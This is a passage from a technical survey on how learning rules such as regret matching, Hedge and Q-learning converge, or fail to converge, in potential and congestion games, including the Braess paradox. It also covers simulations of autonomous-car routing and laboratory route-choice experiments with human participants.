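Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, is less abrupt than fictitious play and needs no step size. A player calculates a regret for each option, equal to what the player would have earned by choosing that option in every round so far minus what the player actually earned. The player then chooses among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets. If no option has positive regret, the player keeps its previous probabilities.

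Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove that regret matching can also be very slow on a version of the staircase. With m options per player and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the players can need m^Ω(m) rounds to reach a 1/(2m)-equilibrium, which means the number of rounds grows at least as fast as m raised to some constant multiple of m. The result holds whether the players adjust together or in turn, and the same bound holds in a modified game when they start by choosing uniformly at random.

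Negative regret causes the slow convergence. If an option has a regret of −800 and its payoff is now 1 higher per round than that of the option in use, regret matching gives it no probability for 800 rounds. Average play can already be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium during this time, since getting within ε of one takes only a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². It is not known whether regret matching always converges to Nash equilibrium in potential games, even after a very long time.

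A small change to the rule removes the delay. Regret matching⁺, which Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets every negative regret to zero after each round, so an option gains positive regret as soon as it begins to perform better.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule reaches an ε-equilibrium of any potential game in at most

1 + (mR)²/ε⁴

rounds, where R is the range of the potential, if players take turns and adjust only when they could gain more than ε. For eight options, R = 1 and ε = 1/16, the bound is about 4.2 million rounds, compared with the 110 billion that fictitious play needs on the staircase. If players also shrink their stored regrets by a fixed percentage each round, the bound grows only as 1/ε². When everyone adjusts at once, the general bound for the standard rule is weaker and grows as 1/ε⁸.

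### Hedge and related rules

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that Hedge can also take exponentially many rounds, even though it always gives every option some probability. The theorem covers the follow-the-regularised-leader family, in which players choose probabilities by balancing total past payoffs against a penalty, provided that the penalty treats all options alike. In two-player potential games with m options each, these rules can take 2^Ω(m log m) rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium, where 1/ε is only polynomial in m. This holds whether the step size is fixed or shrinks as t^(−a) for any a below 1.

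Hedge gives a neglected option too little probability to speed up convergence. With a step size of 0.1, a shortfall of 845 makes column 3 about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ times as likely as column 2. Smaller steps make players mix more, which complicates the proof. But a player who has begun to switch finishes in a time proportional to 1/η, or t^a, while the other player needs a time proportional to t to respond. The players therefore still climb one stair at a time and are not near equilibrium until they reach the top.

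Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues show that if steps are small enough, these rules never make the potential worse, even when all players adjust together. But the potential can stay almost constant for a very long time, so steady play is not evidence of equilibrium. For example, if one option had a payoff of 1 and another had a payoff of 0 for a thousand rounds, reversing the payoffs barely changes the player's probabilities at first, although the player is now choosing the worse option.

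They also prove an upper bound for every no-regret rule, if players take turns and change strategy only when the rule's proposal improves their current payoff by at least ε. Play then reaches a 2ε-equilibrium within a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε². These conditions exclude the no-regret players who follow a fixed timetable and never reach equilibrium.

### More players and longer staircases

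With many players, a staircase can be far longer. Suppose n players each have two options. The 2ⁿ possible states are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two states that differ in one player's choice. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues use a path along these edges called a snake, which never passes next to a corner that it visited earlier, except the one it has just left. For three players, one snake is

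000, 001, 011, 111, 110

where each digit is one player's choice. Every player earns the state's position on the path, or nothing if the state is off the path. At each corner before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and this leads to the next corner.

Snakes can visit a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ corners. Under fictitious play, play stays at the k-th corner for at least (k − 1)! rounds, so the total number of rounds is doubly exponential in n. With five players, the longest snake has 14 corners, and play stays at the thirteenth alone for at least 479 million rounds.

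### Why forgetting helps

Mirror descent adjusts the current probabilities using only the latest payoffs, whereas follow-the-regularised-leader recalculates them from the whole history. The penalty determines whether this difference matters. Hedge with a fixed step size belongs to both families, because its probabilities, even when tiny, preserve the full record of past payoffs. The exponential lower bound therefore applies to it under either description.

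The two families differ when the penalty is smooth, such as squared distance. With squared distance, mirror descent becomes projected gradient descent, which can set an option's probability to exactly zero and so lose the record of how badly that option did before. Suppose both players are at the payoff of 6 and use a step size of 0.1. The column player shifts 5 percentage points of probability to column 3 each round and completes the switch in 20 rounds, however long the earlier stages lasted. Follow-the-regularised-leader with the same penalty, starting from the totals in the fictitious-play example, would need about 835 rounds before it gave column 3 any probability.

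Mirror descent reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² if the penalty is smooth and the steps are small enough. Regret matching and regret matching⁺ differ in much the same way as follow-the-regularised-leader and mirror descent. Farina and colleagues showed in 2021 that regret matching is follow-the-regularised-leader in a suitably enlarged space, and that regret matching⁺ is mirror descent in that space.

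### From the staircase to roads

The staircase game is a congestion game, because every potential game is equivalent to one. The conversion is simple for two players. One driver chooses an east–west street in a grid and the other chooses a north–south street. Neither can turn, so they share exactly one crossing. If a crossing costs nothing when one driver uses it, and costs each driver 7 minus the staircase payoff for that pair of streets when both do, the drivers face the same choices as in the staircase game. The grid needs only 16 crossings, or m² with m streets in each direction, and the cost of a crossing never falls as more drivers use it.

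For n players with two options each, the same method needs 2ⁿ resources, one for every state. Each resource has zero cost unless all n players use it. The doubly exponential bound is therefore only singly exponential in the number of resources.

These games have a precise pattern of costs that no road planner would produce, and a single driver can change which street is best for another. In a nonatomic game, the potential is convex, so gradually shifting traffic from any state towards equilibrium never raises the potential. A large population of drivers with the same origin and destination therefore cannot get stuck in such a long sequence of improving moves, and the convergence bounds for the replicator equation and no-regret learning are polynomial.

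Long sequences of single switches are also less of a concern when costs have a limited range. If drivers ignore savings of less than a second and no link takes more than an hour, 1,000 drivers on 1,000 links can make at most 3.6 billion improving switches. This bound is far too large to be a useful forecast, but it grows only in proportion to the number of drivers times the number of links. Limiting the range of costs doesn't help with the staircase, whose payoffs are already small whole numbers, because its slow convergence comes from the players' memories.

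Commuters probably give yesterday's trip more weight than one from years ago. If the staircase players instead gave the latest round a weight of 3 per cent, as in Marden's simulation, the column player would leave the payoff of 6 after about 59 rounds, however long the previous stage had lasted. Regret matching has also done better in some traffic models than in its worst case. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues cite 2014 work by Ma and Gerber that reported fast convergence in a class of congestion games.

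## Simulations of reinforcement learners choosing routes

Most proofs so far cover either simple learning rules or simple networks, and the proofs of chaos for Hedge mainly concern two roads. Researchers can use simulations to also study neural networks that choose routes, commuters who learn at different speeds, and junctions where one stream of cars has to wait for another. But each result depends on the parameters the researchers chose, and changing the learning rate can make a population cycle instead of settling.

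### Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its choices by trial and error, using a numerical reward. One of the simplest methods is Q-learning. For each action a, the agent keeps a running estimate Q(a) of its cost. After choosing a and incurring a cost c, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (c − Q(a))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives recent rounds more weight. In most rounds the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. (The general form of Q-learning keeps separate estimates for different situations, but these agents face the same situation every day.)

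Day-to-day traffic models average costs in the same way, but here the agent updates only its cost estimate for the route it took, as in the model by Cominetti and colleagues. Their convergence theorem does not apply, because α stays constant and the agent almost always takes the route with the lowest estimated cost.

### The Braess paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can increase every driver's travel time at equilibrium. Suppose drivers can take an upper or a lower path. Each path has one link whose travel time equals the share of drivers on it and one link whose travel time is always 1. The variable link comes first on the upper path and second on the lower one. At equilibrium half the drivers take each path, and everyone's travel time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

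Now a free link joins the midpoints of the two paths. Drivers can use it to take both variable links and avoid both constant ones. Since a variable link never costs more than 1, this crossing path is never worse than the other two. If everyone takes it, both variable links cost 1 and each driver's total cost is 2. Nobody can gain by returning to an old path, because those also cost 2. The price of anarchy is 4/3, as on Pigou's roads.

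This game should be easy to learn, since a driver does not have to predict what anyone else will do. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulated 100 Q-learners on this network for 100,000 rounds and ran each combination of parameters 40 times. The exploration rate stayed at 0.01 throughout.

When agents learned only from the path they took, they approached the equilibrium but did not stay there. The average cost dropped suddenly towards 1.5, climbed gradually back towards 2, and dropped again. This happened even when all the agents started at the equilibrium. The long-run average cost was lowest for learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the cycles were much longer, with long flat stretches near equilibrium, and the average cost was higher.

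Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to out-of-date estimates. When nearly everyone is on the crossing path, its cost is close to 2, and some agents still have older, lower estimates for the other paths. If many of them leave together and divide evenly between those paths, each has a cost of about 1.5, so leaving seems to have been a good decision. The crossing path would now cost little more than 1, but these agents still estimate it at nearly 2.

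Agents on the other paths discover the crossing path's lower cost only by exploring, and each tries that path about once in 300 rounds. With α = 0.7, a single trip at a cost of 1.01 lowers the agent's estimate from 2 to about 1.31, which is enough to make it stay. With α = 0.01, it would take about 70 such trips to make the agent stay. Each agent who returns to the crossing path raises the other agents' costs, until the average cost is close to 2 again.

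The researchers also let agents learn the costs of paths they had not taken, using a second learning rate. When the two rates were equal, the cycles disappeared and costs rose to the equilibrium level. Each agent gained by using the extra information, but all were worse off when everyone had it.

### Is this collusion?

Carissimo and colleagues call the lower average cost tacit collusion, by analogy with pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The analogy is loose, because colluding firms usually keep prices high because they expect retaliation if they undercut each other, and these Q-learners cannot retaliate. Each stores three numbers and has no record of what the others did. They do better than equilibrium because they are slow to learn that they could gain by switching routes.

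The word "collusion" fits better when applied to the designers who choose the parameters. If everyone else uses a learning rate of α = 0.6, a designer does best with a rate of about 0.01, because slow learning averages out the fluctuations that the others cause. If everyone else learns very slowly, a fast learner does better. No shared learning rate was an equilibrium of this game between designers. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that similar cycles among pricing algorithms could be evidence that their designers had colluded on the parameters. But designers who all kept the default settings of the same software would produce the same cycles without any agreement.

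### Autonomous cars in simulated cities

Larger simulations use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the route or estimates its value. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for autonomous cars that share a city with human drivers. It runs on SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each car individually through streets and junctions.

The simulations used three networks, ranging from St. Arnoult in France, with 222 drivers, to Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035. Simulated human drivers first learned for 200 days, each choosing among four routes. Autonomous cars then replaced 40 per cent of them and trained for 6,000 days while the remaining humans kept their routes. The simulations ran for another 100 days to test the result.

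Two of the four algorithms, IQL and IPPO, rewarded each car for keeping its own travel time short, so their natural target is an equilibrium among the cars. IQL is Q-learning with neural networks, while IPPO adjusts the choice probabilities directly and limits the size of each change. The other two, MAPPO and QMIX, rewarded the cars for keeping the fleet's average travel time short. This target leaves out the human drivers, so it is neither an equilibrium nor the lowest total travel time.

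The table shows mean travel times in minutes from the best of three runs. The "before" column covers all drivers, and the others cover only the autonomous cars. "Empty-road" cars always take the route that would be fastest without traffic.

| City | Before | IPPO | IQL | MAPPO | QMIX | Empty-road | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
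| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

The cars that ignored traffic beat every learning algorithm in every city. Several of the learners did little better than random choice. QMIX beat the human average in St. Arnoult in two of three runs, but the margin in the table is about two seconds, and the drivers who switched may have had shorter trips. The average travel time for all drivers in the town rose from 3.15 to 3.20 minutes. Training QMIX for 20,000 days did not help.

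### Two routes and a give-way sign

The same research group found a problem in a much smaller network. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 vehicles with two routes that merge. Vehicles on the shorter route must give way to those on the longer one. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if all drivers take the short route and 65.9 seconds if all take the long one. Both states are equilibria, even the slower one, because a driver who returned alone to the short route would have to wait for everybody else at the junction.

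This is not strictly a congestion game, because the delay on the short route also depends on the load on the long route. The effect is also one-sided. In one state of a later simulation on the same network, removing a particular car from the long route would have saved a car on the short route 21 seconds, but removing the short-route car would have saved the long-route car no time. The convergence proofs based on Rosenthal's potential therefore do not apply.

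Every algorithm quickly found the best route when a single autonomous car replaced a human driver, but some had difficulty once three to five cars were learning at once. With ten cars, only IPPO and MAPPO converged, while the other five algorithms were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 days, or about 22 years. Starting from the better equilibrium, IPPO and MAPPO needed thousands of days to converge, and the average trip in the test phase lasted 57.4 seconds with IPPO and 54.0 with MAPPO, compared with 67 to 72 seconds for the others.

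The target in this experiment was the equilibrium where the cars started, which in the first case also had the lowest total travel time. When the human drivers could adapt too, IPPO and MAPPO moved traffic from the better equilibrium towards the worse one, and trips averaged 70 to 72 seconds. The outcome therefore depended on how the humans reacted, and Psarou and colleagues say existing simulators cannot yet predict human reactions well enough for training.

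### Rewards that include other drivers' delays

One remedy is to reward each car for reducing both its own travel time and the delay it causes others. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, added the two together. They measured the delay a car caused by simulating each day again without it, keeping everyone else's route the same.

Theory gives good reason to expect this to help. A car's own travel time plus the delay it causes equals the total travel time with the car minus the total without it, and the second total does not depend on the car's route. So if the two parts of the reward have equal weight, a car that switches routes changes its reward by exactly as much as the total travel time changes. The total travel time becomes a potential function for the cars, even at a junction where the original game has none, and the target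 moves from the ordinary equilibrium towards the lowest total travel time.

On the network with the give-way sign, trips by ten selfish cars trained with three algorithms averaged 62 to 66 seconds. With the added reward, these fell to 57 to 59 seconds, and the human drivers' trips fell from between 64 and 70 seconds to about 51. The cars came close to the best state within about 100 to 400 days.

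These cars' reward, however, gave far more weight to their effect on other drivers than to their own travel time, which made them almost purely altruistic. The formula capped the effect on each other driver at 1 and multiplied it by 200, so delaying one driver by two seconds counted as much as 193 seconds of the car's own time. This works on the toy network because the best state for everyone is also an equilibrium there. Psarou and colleagues prove that the added reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged if the route that is better for a car is also better for others. That condition fails in the Braess network, where the crossing path helps the driver who takes it and hurts everybody else.

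They also tried St. Arnoult with 111 drivers, ten of them autonomous, and a much lower weight of 0.3. After 300 days of training, the total travel time was 27,489 seconds, compared with 27,494 for selfish cars. This difference of 0.02 per cent is smaller than the variation between runs. The ten cars together saved 7.2 seconds, and one car accounted for 7.1 of those.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence from a larger test, with 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins. After 300 days of human learning, the autonomous cars trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes a choice more likely if it led to a good reward. The table shows the travel time saved in Ingolstadt with 40 per cent autonomous cars, compared with before they arrived. Negative numbers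 mean that trips took longer.

| Cars that count others' delays (weight 0.1) | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| The most influential 40% | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |

The social reward reduced the human drivers' loss by about a third. The autonomous cars' extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance, since their results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. When only the most influential 10 per cent counted others' delays, those cars were 0.18 per cent slower than before, while the selfish ones were 4.21 per cent faster. An owner who could choose the setting would therefore have a reason to choose the selfish one.

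Raising the weight to 0.2 helped the human drivers slightly more but cancelled the improvement for traffic as a whole. This is puzzling, because cars with a weight of 1 should minimise total travel time. The cars may have become stuck in a state that no single car could improve. Noise may also be the cause, because a higher weight makes each car's reward depend more on small changes in the trips of a thousand other vehicles.

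### Commuters who learn at different speeds

Populations can also differ in how quickly they learn. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 Q-learners, half from each of two origins, for 10,000 rounds with each of 40 random seeds. The average learning rate was 0.2, but one group's rate could be up to five times the other's, for example 0.33 and 0.07. The learners explored less over time. The learning rates represent differences in resources, since people with more time, money or information can try new routes more easily.

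The first network was a version of Braess's with two origins. With equal learning rates, the total cost settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the total was similar, but after the new link opened, the group that learned faster had shorter trips, and this advantage persisted. The faster learners found the useful routes while the slower ones were still acting on old estimates.

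Michailidis and colleagues report that the link raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400. The cost functions printed in the paper give 400 both with and without the link, so the simulations may have used different functions. The inequality result does not depend on the exact size of the paradox, but attributing it to the link is harder if the costs are uncertain.

Their second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with travellers from the west and east going to Central Station. They compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the network with that line, and a possible extension from the west to Amstel station. The equilibrium is also the optimum in all three cases, and each extension reduces the total cost and the gap between the two groups at equilibrium.

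With equal learning rates, the total cost eventually reached this optimum. With unequal rates, it still did in the first two networks, but sometimes only after thousands of rounds. After the North–South line opened, western travellers ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium if the eastern group learned faster. Before the line opened, the western group had only one route, so its learning speed could not matter. With the further extension, the total cost stayed above the optimum for some ratios of learning rates.

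### Game, algorithm or simulator?

The Braess cycles come from the algorithm. In *D3C* (2020), agents that learned by gradient descent on a Braess network converged to the equilibrium, where the total cost was 80/65 (about 1.23) times the minimum. Even Q-learners reach it if they see the cost of every path. How they explore also matters. *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, by Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan, shows that smooth Q-learning converges to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium in any network game, a class in which players interact with their neighbours on a graph. Smooth Q-learners choose actions with better estimated values more often, rather than always choosing the one with the best estimate, so a small change in an estimate does not reverse their choice.

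The failures in the URB benchmark also seem to come mainly from the algorithms and their set-up rather than from Ingolstadt's roads. In the same city, with the same number of vehicles and share of autonomous cars, selfish learners using REINFORCE became 3.7 per cent faster than the drivers they replaced. These learners trained for longer and received an estimate of each route's travel time, whereas the cars in the benchmark saw only which routes earlier cars had taken.

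Akman and colleagues found that many settings of their human model were unstable, and chose a simpler model that settled. The steady human baseline is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is not evidence that people settle when software does not.

Steady play can also be misleading evidence of equilibrium. When exploration fades, as in the metro simulations, route choices can stop changing only because the agents have stopped learning. The same could happen with Horowitz's drivers.

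Travel times alone cannot show whether the simulated cars were near equilibrium. Researchers would need the deviation gain, which they could measure by rerunning one day with a single car on another route. For the 414 autonomous cars in Ingolstadt, with three alternative routes each, this would take 1,242 runs. At the benchmark's speed of about 30 seconds per simulated day, the runs would take less than eleven hours, compared with about 150 hours to train QMIX once.

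## Laboratory experiments with people

Simulated drivers follow whatever rule their designers give them, so researchers use laboratory experiments to find out how people choose. Volunteers repeatedly pick a route on a computer and earn more money for shorter simulated trips. Because the researchers set the cost functions, they know where the equilibrium is and can measure how far play is from it.

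### Eighteen drivers and two roads

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2n units of time with n people on it, and the side road took 12 + 3n. The participants did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if both carried the same number of people. In each round they earned 40 points minus their travel time. In six groups, participants saw only their own travel time, and in six others they also saw the time on the other road.

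At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, and everyone's travel time is 30. Anyone who switched roads alone would take 32 or 33. The group has almost nothing to gain by cooperating, since the best split, 11 to 7, reduces the total time only from 540 to 539.

The average travel times in the table follow from the loads. The mixed equilibrium is the one where everyone takes the main road with the same probability, 58/85 or about 0.68.

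| | Pure equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium | Groups that saw own time | Groups that saw both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number on side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Road changes per round | 0 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Average travel time | 30 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 30.8 |

The average load was close to equilibrium in every session, but the load in individual rounds kept varying until the end. Its standard deviation was between 1.53 and 1.94 in all twelve sessions, so a typical round was nearly two people away from equilibrium. When eight people take the side road, for example, each person's trip takes 36, but one who moved to the main road would need only 28. The deviation gain is then more than a fifth of the travel time.

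Players at the mixed equilibrium would also produce varying loads, but Selten and colleagues reject this explanation. All twelve sessions had an average above the predicted 5.72. The difference is small, but chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.08 over 2,400 rounds. Players at the mixed equilibrium would also change roads 72 per cent more often than the participants did.

This rules out only the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probability. In another equilibrium, seven players always take the main road, one always takes the side road, and the other ten randomise about evenly. This gives an average of 5.9 people on the side road, a standard deviation of 1.6 and 5 changes per round, which is much closer to the data. But only four of the 216 participants never changed roads, so this equilibrium does not accurately describe individual behaviour either.

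Showing people the travel times on both roads made play slightly steadier, and the groups that saw both times earned more. Selten and colleagues think the other groups changed roads more often because people who see only their own time have to try the other road to find out how long it takes. With six groups in each condition, the evidence is modest, and the difference in the mean number of road changes was not significant at the 5 per cent level. However, in every session where people saw both times, changes became rarer over the 200 rounds, and play might have settled further with more rounds.

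### Direct and contrary responders

Selten and colleagues also examined how each person reacted to good and bad rounds. A direct responder changes roads after a payoff below the equilibrium payoff of 10 and stays after a payoff above it. A contrary responder does the opposite, expecting that a good day on one road will attract a crowd there the next day. The researchers measured this tendency with the Yule coefficient,

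Q = (c⁻s⁺ − c⁺s⁻) / (c⁻s⁺ + c⁺s⁻)

where c counts the times a person changed roads, s counts the times they stayed, and the signs mark payoffs below and above 10. Someone who changes after 30 of 80 bad rounds and after 10 of 80 good ones has Q = 0.62. With cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5, 44 per cent of participants were direct responders, 14 per cent were contrary responders, and 42 per cent were neither.

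Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues point out in *How individuals learn to take turns* that Q is usually +1 or −1 if just one of the four counts is zero, so a person who changed roads only once can look like an extreme type. However, Selten and colleagues checked whether people with extreme values changed roads less often and found no correlation.

In every session, people who changed roads more often earned less. This does not prove that changing roads lowered their earnings, because direct responders change roads after a bad round.

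To explain these patterns, the researchers simulated players with four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. Each player keeps a score for every strategy and picks one with probability proportional to its score. The player then adds the payoff to that strategy's score or, if the payoff is negative, adds the size of the loss to the other three scores.

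Of the 12,100 combinations of starting scores the researchers tried, only one (4, 3, 3 and 2) kept the averages of six statistics within the range observed in the twelve sessions. This is a fairly weak test, since they chose the scores to fit the same data.

The model does show how identical players can become different. The starting scores add up to 12 and a typical payoff is about 9, so luck in the first few rounds strongly affects which strategy a player comes to prefer. After 100 rounds the scores add up to about 900, so one more payoff hardly matters. By then the players have almost stopped learning, but those who have learned to respond to good and bad rounds keep changing roads.

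### Attraction to particular routes

Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, tested whether such results depend on the particular roads. They recruited 312 students at Tianjin University for eight scenarios with two or three parallel routes, in groups of 16, or 24 in one scenario. After each round, everyone saw the travel times on all routes. One session ran for 50 rounds, and the computer ended each of the others at a random point between about 75 and 110 rounds.

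Again, average loads were close to equilibrium and the loads kept fluctuating. Qi and colleagues note that Iida, Akiyama and Uchida found the same in 1992, in what may have been the first experiment of this kind.

Average travel times can differ between routes even when average loads are near equilibrium. In the scenario with 24 people, travel time rose with the square of the load, and all three routes would have taken 70 at equilibrium. The smallest route carried 4.13 people on average, close to the equilibrium load of 4, but its travel time averaged 78, compared with 71 on the other two. When travel time rises more and more steeply with load, crowded days add more time than quiet days save.

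People also treated the routes differently. In one scenario, route 1 took 10 + 4n and route 2 took 24 + 6n, where n is the number of people on that route. In equilibrium, 11 people take route 1 and 5 take route 2. The table shows how many people left their route after a round in which its travel time differed from the other route's by 20.

| Last round | Left route 1 | Left route 2 |
|---|---|---|
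| Own route was quicker by 20 | 12% | 29% |
| Own route was slower by 20 | 27% | 48% |

Even when one route was much quicker, some of the people on it left and most of those on the slower route stayed. For the same time difference, people were more likely to leave the smaller route. This effect disappeared when the two routes were identical.

Part of that effect is arithmetic. If the loads stay near 11 and 5, about as many people must switch in one direction as in the other, so each user of the smaller route has to leave about 2.2 times as often as each user of the larger one. The arithmetic doesn't explain why people switch at these rates. A logit formula that used only the last round's times wouldn't explain it either, because it would divide people evenly when both routes took equally long.

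Qi and colleagues therefore give each route i an attraction η(i). Only a fraction 1 − η(i) of the people on route i reconsider their choice. Those who reconsider choose by the logit formula, with each route's travel time multiplied by 1 − η(i).

In this scenario, the fitted attractions are 0.555 for route 1 and 0.403 for route 2. When both routes take 54, about 45 per cent of participants on route 1 reconsider and 39 per cent of them choose route 2, so 17.5 per cent switch. On route 2, 60 per cent reconsider and 61 per cent of them choose route 1, so 36 per cent switch. Equal numbers switch each way when about 10.8 participants are on route 1 and 5.2 on route 2, close to the observed averages of 10.9 and 5.1.

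The researchers suggest that people may be avoiding risk, because the less attractive routes had more variable travel times. But those routes also had less capacity, so the experiments cannot show whether risk or capacity made them less attractive. The model also needs new attractions for every scenario, which limits its use for predicting traffic on a road nobody has used yet.

### Why the loads keep varying

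Qi and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of their model converges to a single split, but the participants never settled on one. In *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II*, they therefore simulated people who each switch independently with the probabilities from the model. The simulated loads keep varying indefinitely, as in Cascetta's random process. Their distribution was close to the observed one in all eight scenarios. The number of people switching also matched the model in most situations, except at the equilibrium split in two scenarios.

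Judging by the fitted numbers, most of the variation appears to be chance. If 17.5 per cent of 11 people and 36 per cent of 5 people switch independently, the next round's load has a standard deviation of about 1.7, slightly more than the 1.52 observed. Overshooting adds very little. Near equilibrium, one person too many on route 1 leads to an expected shortfall there of less than 0.1 of a person in the next round.

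With 16 people, a standard deviation of 1.7 is about 10 per cent of the traffic. If 16,000 people behaved in the same way on roads with proportionally more capacity, the standard deviation would be about 0.3 per cent of the traffic, although nearly a quarter of them would change routes every day. This extrapolation assumes that people decide independently once they have seen the travel times. The assumption would fail if, for example, many of them followed the same radio advice.

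### Taking turns

The Bonn students could gain almost nothing by cooperating. Helbing and colleagues studied a game in which two players can gain a lot. Each chooses between a freeway and a side road, with these payoffs for the first player:

| | Other takes freeway | Other takes side road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes freeway | 0 | 300 |
| Takes side road | −100 | −200 |

The freeway is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to take it and earn 0. If they use different roads, one earns 300 and the other loses 100, so they can each average 100 a round by taking turns on the freeway.

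Twenty-four pairs each played at least 300 rounds. Most began near the equilibrium, but 17 pairs eventually settled into taking turns. One typical pair took about 220 rounds to do so.

Repetition makes this possible because players can respond to each other's earlier choices. Suppose a player stays on the freeway when it is their turn to take the side road. That player earns 0 instead of −100 in that round, but if the partner then takes the freeway for good, both earn 0 in every later round instead of averaging 100. Cheating does not raise a player's expected earnings if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

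No-regret learners could not sustain this cooperation. Regret is calculated as if the partner would keep alternating whatever the player did, although the partner would stop cooperating. Against a partner who kept alternating, always taking the freeway would earn 150 per round, so each player has a regret of 50 per round for as long as they take turns. Two players with vanishing regret would therefore end up on the freeway together in nearly every round.

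Cooperation is much harder in larger groups. One difficulty is getting started. Helbing and colleagues treat early changes of route as random and calculate how long it takes until half the players happen to move one way while the other half move the other way. If each of N players changes routes in a fraction r of rounds, the expected wait is

2ᴺ · ((N/2)!)² / (N! · rᴺ)

rounds. With r = 0.2, this is 50 rounds for two players, about 1,700 for four, and about 20 trillion for eighteen. People who understand the idea need not wait for such a coincidence. When pairs who had already learned to take turns joined to form groups of four, they quickly did so again, whereas inexperienced groups of four rarely managed it within 300 rounds.

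Punishing cheaters is also harder in a larger group. In a pair, a player who retaliates by taking the freeway out of turn hurts only the partner who cheated, but with more players this hurts everyone on the freeway, including those who cooperated. Helbing and colleagues conclude that this kind of cooperation is unlikely to appear by itself in real traffic.

Even the pairs had some help from the instructions, which explained that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint made people change routes 75 per cent more often than in control experiments.

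### The Braess network in the laboratory

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether people would fall into the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off at equilibrium. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) describe Braess's original example, in which six drivers each need 83 minutes at the pure equilibrium without the new road and 92 with it. At the symmetric mixed equilibria, the time rises less, from 88.5 to 93.7 minutes.

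Rapoport and colleagues ran two experiments, each with a different network, in which fairly large groups repeatedly chose routes with and without the added links. With the links added, people converged to the equilibrium routes although their earnings fell sharply, contrary to one hypothesis that they would learn to avoid the paradox with experience. The turn-taking pairs did not converge to equilibrium in this way, and neither did the Q-learners of Carissimo and colleagues, which kept drifting away from the equilibrium of a Braess network.

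At equilibrium in Braess's example, two drivers take each of three routes, so the players must work out who goes where. In this respect, the example is harder to learn than the network that Carissimo and colleagues simulated, where everyone takes the same path at equilibrium.

### Estimating learning rates from choices

Kiet Lam, Walid Krichene and Alexandre Bayen used an online experiment to estimate how quickly people learn. They built a web application and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The application assigned each player an origin and a destination on a shared network. In each round, a player chose how to divide traffic among the available routes and then saw the cost of each route.

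The researchers assumed that each player follows Hedge with an unknown step size η. For any value of η, Hedge predicts the player's next division from the last one and the latest costs. They estimated η as the value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and the player's actual division. The divergence is a convex function of η, so its minimum is easy to find.

For example, suppose a player divides traffic evenly between two routes with costs of 1 and 3, then puts 73 per cent on the lower-cost route. The ratio of traffic on that route to traffic on the other rises from 1 to about 2.7. Hedge multiplies this ratio by e raised to the power 2η, so η is about 0.5. With only two routes, any partial shift towards the lower-cost one can be fitted exactly by some η, so a single round cannot test whether the player uses Hedge. Predicting later choices is a better test,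 and the researchers found that the estimates did this over short horizons.

After an initial period of exploration, the players' combined choices stayed close to the set of equilibria. They came closer to settling than in the Bonn and Tianjin experiments, but the task was also easier. Players could split their traffic, sending for example 70 per cent one way and 30 per cent the other, instead of picking a single road each day. This removes the main source of chance variation in small groups.

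### Students, small payments and simulated drivers

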